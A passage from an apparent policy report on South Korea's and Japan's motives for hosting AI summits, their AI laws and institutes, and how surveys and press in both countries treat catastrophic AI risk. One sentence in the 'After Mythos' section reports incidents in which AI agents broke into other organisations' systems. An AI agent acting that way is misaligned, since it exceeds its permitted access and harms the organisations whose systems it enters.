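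Mok thinks South Korea caught the "AI safety bug" by hosting the Seoul summit, and that its politicians then legislated quickly to be at the forefront. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, writing in July 2026, see the country as both a technology power and a middle power that can link richer and poorer countries.

The argument fits Japan less well, because Japan is already in the G7 and its economy is more than twice the size of South Korea's. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model where it is made. Japan and South Korea both fit that definition.

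### What each motive predicts

If a government hosts a summit mainly for status, we would expect its effort to peak at the event and then move to the next theme, and its officials to talk at home about the country's position in the world. If it believes the risk is real, we would expect it to spend money and make rules afterwards, including on work that foreign guests will never notice. *Middle-Power Korea*, by Snyder, Howe and colleagues, also treats resources as the test, arguing that South Korea can best influence the global agenda by committing enough of them to a few subjects.

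A government's domestic policy is better evidence of why it hosted a summit than an institution that outlasts the summit. South Korea promoted green growth abroad and still hosts the Global Green Growth Institute in Seoul. Yet Draudt-Véjares calls its domestic record on renewable energy mixed, and thinks its energy diplomacy is partly meant to make up for this. A government can evidently keep an international project going for years while doing much less about the same problem at home.

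### The 2024 summit in Seoul

Britain announced on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, that South Korea would host the next one (The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits*, 2023). It isn't clear whether South Korea had asked to host or Britain had offered. Either way, South Korea took on a British agenda, as the meeting was meant to monitor progress on the Bletchley principles, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*.

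A week later, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT said the country was "becoming a global leader in normative discussions on AI". It also reported that the delegation had used its meetings at Bletchley to ask for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, a clear case of hosting diplomacy. But the minister, Lee Jong-ho, also named safety testing and safety institutes as topics to prepare for the next summit.

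At home, the South Korean government presented the summit mostly as a way to raise the country's international standing. On 20 May 2024, the day before it began, Park Sang-wook, the president's science chief, said that leadership on AI norms would increase the country's influence and lay the foundation for a place in the "AI G3", the top three AI powers (Asia Business Daily, *Presidential Office*). He also promised to urge companies to join safety efforts. After the summit, Lee Jong-ho spoke of "the leadership we secured by hosting" (Philippine News Agency, *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*, 2024).

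The ministry also pointed out that the ministers' statement included South Korea's vision for low-power AI chips. Lee had promoted those chips at Bletchley, and his successor promoted them again in Paris. Across the three summits, South Korea raised them more consistently than weapons or loss of control, and it has a large chip industry that could sell them.

At a forum held alongside the Seoul summit, keynote speaker Andrew Ng told governments to regulate particular applications rather than general-purpose technologies such as large language models. His advice was close to the opposite of what the ministers signed that day, though inviting him did not mean the organizers agreed with him.

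After the summit, South Korea got its institute and its law, though the institute has six technical evaluators and the ministry has mostly paused enforcement of the law. Four months after the summit, President Yoon opened a presidential committee on AI to make the country one of the top three in AI (South Korea's presidential office's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024)). His office had linked the summit to the same goal in May.

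A meeting on 28 March 2025 is hard to explain as a search for status. The deputy national security adviser, who had briefed reporters before the Seoul summit, brought together officials from seven agencies to plan a response to security threats from AI (South Korea's presidential office's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025)). Yoon was suspended from office at the time, and no foreign leaders attended. It was only a meeting of officials, and security threats from AI are a wider subject than frontier risk, but a government interested only in prestige had little reason to hold it.

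### From armies to economic growth

South Korea hosted the second summit on responsible military AI (REAIM) on 9 and 10 September 2024. This series had also begun abroad, and Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, credited the Netherlands with launching it the year before. More than 90 states took part and 61 supported a "Blueprint for Action" on keeping humans responsible for military AI, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). One session covered the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and Korean companies promoted their products in the hotel lobby.

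Later that year, South Korea and the Netherlands submitted the first resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed three months after the summit, exempts AI used solely for defence. This isn't unusual, since the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption, but it means South Korea promoted norms abroad that its main AI law doesn't cover.

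South Korea chaired the UN Security Council in September 2025. The chair rotates monthly in alphabetical order, so the government's relevant choice was to make AI the subject of its main event. Before President Lee's trip to the UN that month, a presidential spokesperson told reporters that diplomacy during the visit would "elevate our status as a responsible global power" (Asia Business Daily's *President Lee to Deliver First UN General Assembly Address on 23rd*).

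President Lee Jae-myung's UN Security Council speech is the best single piece of evidence that South Korea's concern about frontier risk was sincere. According to the text Asia Business Daily published as *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, he raised experts' warnings that AI could lead to human extinction, and said the cause would probably be a failure to create universal norms. He also spoke of AI getting out of control, though the results he described were misinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. The speech went well beyond what Yoon or Kishida said at the Seoul summit. He was not required to raise extinction, and a speech about growth and development would have served the country's image just as well.

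The follow-up was weak. *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists three resolutions that the country steered through the Council that month, none of which was about AI. They concerned Sudan, people missing in Iraq and Kuwait, and a force to suppress gangs. A week before the speech, the science ministry had announced the grace period for the AI Basic Act. The government's AI budget for 2026 nearly tripled to 9.9 trillion won, with plans for a national computing centre and many more chips (MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025)).

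Five weeks after the Council debate, South Korea hosted the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Gyeongju, again by rotation. The leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, which mainly covered growth through innovation, spreading AI skills and benefits more widely, and private investment in infrastructure. The presidential office called it the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both the United States and China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*. In July 2026, after South Korea's year as host had ended, members meeting in Chengdu agreed to keep implementing the initiative (APEC (2026)).

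APEC also gave South Korea an Asia-Pacific AI Center, and officials then had the idea of bringing other international organisations' AI work to the country. This led to the Global AI Hub, which South Korea won over six rivals, including Japan and the United States, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026). The account comes from government and party officials, who have reason to present their own work favourably. Cha Jiho, a lawmaker and one of the negotiators, said that designing global standards with UN agencies would create opportunities for Korean AI companies. In May 2026, nine international organisations and five development banks joined the government in declaring the hub's aims, which concern the climate, health, food and refugees (Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations*)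 and do not include testing dangerous models.

| Event | How South Korea got the role | Main theme | Frontier risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Agreed at Bletchley | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Ministers named weapons and loss of human oversight |
| REAIM, September 2024 | Took over from the Netherlands | Armies' use of AI | A session discussed mass-casualty weapons |
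| Security Council debate, September 2025 | Monthly rotation | Peace and security | Lee mentioned extinction and loss of control |
| APEC, October and November 2025 | Annual rotation | Economic growth | Not among the main points |
| Global AI Hub, May 2026 | Won a contest | Development and aid | Not among the stated aims |

The themes changed roughly as we would expect if hosting was a search for status. By July 2026 President Lee was hosting an AI summit in San Francisco, where he promised to make South Korea "irreplaceable" in the AI supply chain (Nguyen (2026), in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*). The ambition for a UN role in AI survived the change of government. Lee Jong-ho called for an international AI organisation under the UN in November 2023, and in 2026 his successors won a UN-linked hub for South Korea.

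### Japan and the Hiroshima process

The G7 presidency also rotates, so Japan was going to chair the group in 2023 whatever happened in AI. The government chose to start the Hiroshima AI Process at that May's summit, six months after the release of ChatGPT made AI an obvious subject. Kishida represented Hiroshima in parliament, so the name probably had some appeal for him at home. The AI Promotion Act and the second AI plan both make international leadership an aim.

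After its year as G7 chair ended, Japan kept recruiting governments and companies to the process it had started and named, and it was still doing so in 2026, when France held the chair. This is far steadier than South Korea's movement from theme to theme. But each new member also adds to the reputation of Japan's process, so a government seeking status would have kept recruiting too. Most of the companies Japan added are nowhere near the frontier, which counts against the view that it was motivated by concern about frontier risk.

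Japan's spending doesn't fit either explanation well. Its safety institute opened two months after the G7 presidency ended, which suggests some concern about risk, but it had very little money. Kishida's government would presumably have spent more in 2024 if it had been deeply worried. Almost two years after the institute opened, Takaichi's government raised its budget sharply. There would have been less reason to do that if Japan had only wanted prestige, though only part of the money was for frontier AI.

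Japan took on a smaller hosting role in July 2024, when it opened a support centre for AI experts inside NICT in Tokyo. The centre serves the Global Partnership on AI, which already had centres in Montreal and Paris. An international office brings Tokyo some prestige, but the centre's work attracts little public attention, and one of its first projects, SAFE, was on AI safety. This looks like modest but real support for research. It is not evidence of much concern about frontier risk, because a few expert projects cost little money and place no duties on developers.

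### Mixed motives and the limits of hosting

A government can both want prestige and worry about a danger. Takaichi asked for a summit in Japan and a much larger safety institute at the same meeting. Governments' choices when aims conflict are better evidence of their priorities than guesses about which request was sincere. When South Korean industry complained about enforcement, the government gave up investigations for the time being and kept its top-three target. Japan has not yet faced such a clear choice, but it will if its proposed duties for developers reach parliament.

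Seeking status can also push a host to keep its promises. Yoon promised a safety institute in front of other leaders, and it opened six months later and survived his removal. Mok explains the AI Basic Act in a similar way, but he probably gives the summit too much credit. Lawmakers had been working on an AI law before the summit, and their bill had failed, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* noted at the time. The embarrassment of hosting without a law may have helped the next attempt. Embarrassment is most effective at getting a government to do things that foreigners can easily see, such as opening an institute or passing a law. It does little to increase the number of testers or the size of fines, where South Korea's follow-up is weakest.

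The best reply to the argument that hosting was a search for status is that a country without frontier models may have no other way to influence them. Neither Seoul nor Tokyo could have ordered OpenAI or Google to promise in 2024 to hold back a model that was too dangerous, and co-hosting a summit with Britain helped to get that promise. But hosting was never the only means of influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that a middle power's market and regulations can affect how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. South Korea wrote a duty of that kind into law, then said that no model met the conditions for it to apply. A government that had hosted a summit because it had no other influence would be expected to use such a law once it had one.

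## Public opinion and press coverage of catastrophic AI risk

Pollsters have rarely asked Japanese or South Korean people about frontier AI risk. They usually ask whether AI makes people uneasy, what harms they expect from it, and whether they want it regulated. In the best comparative survey, people in both countries are less uneasy about AI than Americans or the British. Japan's expert group cited public anxiety when it recommended a law in February 2025, but its main international evidence came from a survey carried out before ChatGPT's release.

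### General worry

Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives the wording and results of a survey in 25 countries. In spring 2025 Pew interviewed national samples in Japan and South Korea by phone. Pew asked people whether AI's growing role in everyday life left them mainly concerned, mainly excited, or both in equal measure. It also asked how far people trusted their own country, the United States, China and the EU to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

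| Share of adults, 2025 | Japan | South Korea | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 53% | 21% | 47% | 41% |
| More concerned than excited | 28% | 16% | 50% | 39% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 55% | 61% | 38% | 46% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI | 41% | 55% | 44% | 57% |
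| Trust the United States to regulate AI | 41% | 58% | 44% | 37% |
| Trust the EU to regulate AI | 43% | 53% | 43% | 56% |
| Trust China to regulate AI | 7% | 21% | 13% | 24% |

In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly worried about AI. Japan's share was also below the median of 34%. Only a fifth of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI, and 39% of them were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Low awareness might explain some of the country's lack of worry, but the greater excitement among better-informed people suggests it is not the main reason.

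Japanese people trusted the United States and Japan equally to regulate AI, and South Koreans trusted the United States slightly more than their own country. A politician in Tokyo or Seoul who relied on American testers would therefore have faced little public objection, at least in 2025, a year before Washington restricted foreign access to Mythos. Among Japanese respondents, 21% were unsure whether they trusted Japan to regulate AI, and 37% were unsure about the EU.

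Ipsos (2026) reports much higher enthusiasm in South Korea than Pew does, with 74% excited about AI. The two results are compatible because Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, while Ipsos measured excitement and nervousness separately. In the Ipsos survey, for example, 79% of Indians were excited and 63% were nervous. In Pew's survey, 83% of South Koreans were at least as excited as they were concerned.

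Japanese opinion is harder to interpret. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes little confidence that AI will improve people's lives, and much more optimism in China and, on some points, South Korea. But in Ipsos's 2025 data from more than 30 countries, republished by Stanford HAI (2026), Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement with nearly every statement, whether about excitement, trust or nervousness. Japanese people may be indifferent to AI, or they may be slow to agree with survey statements in general. Either would make Japan look pessimistic when people are asked about AI's benefits and unworried when they are asked about its risks.

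### Jobs, fakes and regulation

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the largest recent study covering both countries. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,001 people in each country. Four in five respondents were concerned about bad outcomes from AI, and two in five had experienced or seen one. These outcomes included job losses, misinformation, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, inaccurate results, weakening skills and less human contact.

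Across all 47 countries, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, only two in five thought current laws were adequate, and 87% wanted laws against misinformation made with AI.

Some of the 70% who said yes may have been thinking of fake videos, a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that leaks customers' details, so the figure doesn't necessarily show support for rules on frontier models. South Korea's transparency rules would satisfy some of those people without restricting a model that helps with weapons.

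The evidence from Japan is better. For a University of Tokyo working paper, Ogawa Ryo (2024) interviewed businesses, held group interviews with citizens and ran a public survey. Both businesses and citizens widely accepted the principle that rules should get stricter as the risk grows. A law that applied only to the most dangerous models would fit that principle. Respondents would probably accept strict rules for frontier models if they thought those models were dangerous, but this finding doesn't show that they thought so.

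### Extinction and loss of control

None of these surveys includes a question about whether AI might kill large numbers of people or escape human control. The closest item is cybersecurity, on the Melbourne and KPMG list, but a respondent could easily take that to mean something like password theft.

YouGov asked American adult citizens directly how likely AI was to end humanity, listing it with eight other possible causes of extinction. It then asked everyone except those who had said this was impossible how concerned they were. The design was meant to avoid two biases. Asking first how worried people are about AI ending humanity implies that it could happen, and asking about a pause in AI development just beforehand leads them to think of AI as a threat.

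Japanese or Korean polling on catastrophic AI risk is hard to find. *Public perceptions of AI’s risks and benefits* describes online surveys that asked the Japanese public about AI's dangers, covering 1,377 people in December 2023 and 1,200 in December 2024, plus 500 professionals. The surveys were part of an academic project called "The Dark Side of AI". In the first survey, only 10 to 20% of respondents were aware of using various AI devices and services. The rest would probably be guessing if asked about loss of control, which may be one reason pollsters don't ask.

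Someone can enjoy using a chatbot every day and still think that a future model might help a terrorist, so Pew's 16% does not show that South Koreans dismiss catastrophic risk. The Japanese public's low confidence in existing rules does not show that it fears catastrophe, either.

### The surveys behind Japan's Act

In the summary of its interim report, the expert group behind the AI Promotion Act gave two connected reasons for acting: many people were anxious about AI, and Japan was developing and using it less than other countries. As evidence of the anxiety, it reported that 13% of Japanese respondents thought they could use AI safely under current rules and laws, the lowest share among 17 countries. It also reported that 77% thought AI needed regulation, which was around the middle of the ranking.

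The Cabinet Office took these figures from an earlier KPMG study of 17,193 people. This was evidently the previous round of the Melbourne research, which the University of Melbourne and KPMG say ran in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The expert group printed the results under a caption about attitudes to generative AI, but few respondents could have had a chatbot in mind, let alone a frontier model.

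The 13% figure may also exaggerate how unusual Japan is. The Ipsos data suggest that Japanese respondents are less likely to agree with any statement, which would lower the share who agree that the rules are good enough. The 77% figure is evidence against this explanation, because Japanese people agreed with the statement it measures about as often as people elsewhere.

The group's other charts were more recent but narrower:

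- In a survey of 4,000 people, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against misuse of AI and crime. The same share wanted companies to protect customers' data and privacy better.
- When 1,345 office workers who knew of generative AI described their image of it, 30% chose a mixture of facts and falsehoods.
- A survey of 620 people who were lukewarm about using generative AI asked what would change their minds. The top answers, at 22% each, were a way to monitor and audit its use, a way to tell fact from fake, and rules on privacy and leaks.
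- A survey of companies found more concern in Japan than in the United States about unstable quality, opaque processes and fake content.

Several of these questions are worded as if respondents were potential customers. The last group of individuals was asked, in effect, what was stopping them from using AI. This framing suited a government that wanted people to use AI more, and it helps explain how public anxiety could lead to a law without penalties. If the problem is that people hesitate to use AI, official guidelines may be enough to reassure them, but reassurance doesn't reduce the risk from a model that can help make a pathogen.

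The expert group did include severe risks in its report, but it had no survey showing that the public cared about them.

### How much the public could change

The government also invited comments on the draft report from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. According to the Cabinet Office, it received 4,557 comments, 93% of them from 1,868 individuals and the rest from 38 organisations. Several of the organisations represent groups whose work AI might copy, including music rights holders, record companies, newspapers and animators, so copyright was probably a major topic.

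This was a large response to a technical document, but it came late, as the bill had its basic shape by December. The minutes of the 4 February 2025 meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), show that the council and the study group met for half an hour on the day they published the report. The comments could have changed details, but were unlikely to change the choice between guidance and penalties.

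The government allowed less than a week for comments on the draft of its second AI plan, even less time than it had given for the guidelines. On 23 June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy complained about the short deadline, as it had over the guidelines. Ordinary citizens worried about frontier models would have found it even harder to reply in time than a business federation with a policy staff.

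### News coverage

*Release of the Third AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026), from the Korean institute K-AISI, describes an analysis of keywords in "major news coverage" from November 2025 to January 2026. It doesn't name the outlets, languages or countries. The coverage may be partly or mostly foreign, so the results can't be taken to represent the Korean press.

K-AISI treated the keywords as a network, linking words that the coverage connected, and ranked each word by three measures. Weighted degree is the total strength of a word's links. If "regulation" had two links, one of strength 40 to "EU" and one of strength 25 to "company", its weighted degree would be 65. Eigenvector centrality gives a word more credit for links to words that are themselves well connected, so a link to "risk" might count for more than a link to the name of a minor company. Betweenness centrality measures how often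 a word lies on the shortest route between two others, so it roughly indicates which words join separate topics.

"Regulation" ranked first on the first two measures and "AISI" on betweenness. K-AISI concluded that AI safety was moving from voluntary promises to formal governance, and that AISI was a hub linking policy, technical expertise and international cooperation.

Word links are too weak to support that conclusion. "Regulation" would rank just as high in articles that attacked regulation. South Korea's AI Basic Act also took effect during the last of the three months, so if the sample contained much Korean news, the word was almost certain to rank high. The British, Japanese and Korean institutes all use the initials AISI, and the term's links to other topics in the news don't show that any of these institutes connects governments in practice.

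The method also can't measure how prominent a subject is in the news as a whole, because a word can be central to a small debate that most readers never see. To measure that, K-AISI would have to count stories about catastrophic risk as a share of all stories, or of all stories about AI.

Japanese press coverage has discussed catastrophic risk, sometimes to dispute it. A June commentary in The Japan Times (2025) described a Japanese technology researcher who wanted to redefine AI safety around partnership between people and machines. The writer contrasted this with the warnings of 2023, when Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause and hundreds of AI leaders compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher's idea addresses what happens when machines become powerful, but it gives little help to an official deciding whether a company may release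 a model. The commentary is also a single column in an English-language newspaper, so it is weak evidence of what most Japanese people read.

### After Mythos

The surveys by Pew and by Melbourne and KPMG, and K-AISI's news sample, all predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. They therefore cannot show whether the announcement, or the later incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, changed public opinion or press coverage.

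Asia Today reported a growing view in Japan that companies could not handle the risk alone, which may be a sign of changing public opinion. But it cited no poll, and the view may have been spreading mainly among officials and politicians.

In summer 2026, pollsters were still asking about dangers such as loneliness rather than catastrophic AI risk. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family*, published on 2 August 2026, reports that 24.9% of people in Japan expected more advanced AI to replace their friends and families, while 65.1% did not. The belief was about as common among people in their 50s (31.4%) as among those under 30 (32.5%).

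### Who argues for taking catastrophe seriously

The most prominent early warning in Japan came in April 2024, when, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan NTT and Yomiuri*, the telecoms group NTT and the Yomiuri newspaper group said that social order could collapse if AI went unchecked. The Wall Street Journal, cited in the same article, called them some of the most influential companies in Japanese policymaking. The Japanese government still owns a third of NTT.

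The governing LDP asked for a law on the most dangerous models that same month, but it based its request on the February draft, and the two companies feared social collapse. NTT does not appear to have repeated the warning in its own report under the Hiroshima process a year later.

LDP lawmakers have had much more influence than campaign groups. In December 2025, the party's AI subcommittee published an emergency proposal for a stronger safety institute and a summit in Japan. Prime Minister Takaichi told her ministers to work towards both the same day, so the party and her office had presumably coordinated beforehand.

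Japan's AI Safety Institute has direct access to policymakers. Its director, Murakami Akiko, was deputy chair of the study group that prepared the AI Promotion Act, but the Act still has no rule on loss of control.

In South Korea, the people who raise catastrophic AI risk are more scattered. President Lee raised the possibility of extinction at the UN in September 2025, and Kim Myuhng-Ju, the director of K-AISI, lists loss of control among the risks his institute covers. Neither official has campaigned on the issue. Kim Sung-won's bill on models that threaten national security is the most direct proposal in the National Assembly, but he belongs to the opposition.

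Korean civil society has concentrated on harm from AI already in use. The five chapters of a report on AI in South Korea by Oh and Heewoo (2025), of the digital rights group Jinbonet, cover the public sector, law enforcement, education, social welfare and the AI Basic Act. This is a sensible agenda for a group that defends people's rights against officials and employers. But it meant that when the science ministry paused investigations under the Act, objections were likely to be about surveillance or unfair decisions, and the duty for very large models had few obvious defenders outside government.

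### Whether opinion moved either government

Public opinion does not explain changes in Japanese policy well, because it seems to have changed much less than the policy did. Most Japanese people already wanted AI regulated in 2022. When the Melbourne researchers surveyed 17 countries again two years later, worry had risen across them but attitudes to regulation were stable. The LDP asked for a binding law in 2024, parliament passed a law without penalties in 2025, and officials drafted binding duties in November 2026, after Mythos. All three decisions are consistent with steady public support for regulation.

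Public anxiety may still have helped get a law passed at all. The expert group could cite the 77% figure when it argued that guidelines alone were not enough, and such a figure is useful against business groups that want no law. But the law is much weaker than what most people probably mean by "regulation".

The survey that featured most in South Korea's debate over enforcement measured how ready 101 start-ups were to comply. Because so few people were mainly worried about AI, the government risked little with voters when it deferred fines and investigations. It had also been arguing for minimal regulation since 2023, well before Pew surveyed South Koreans on AI.
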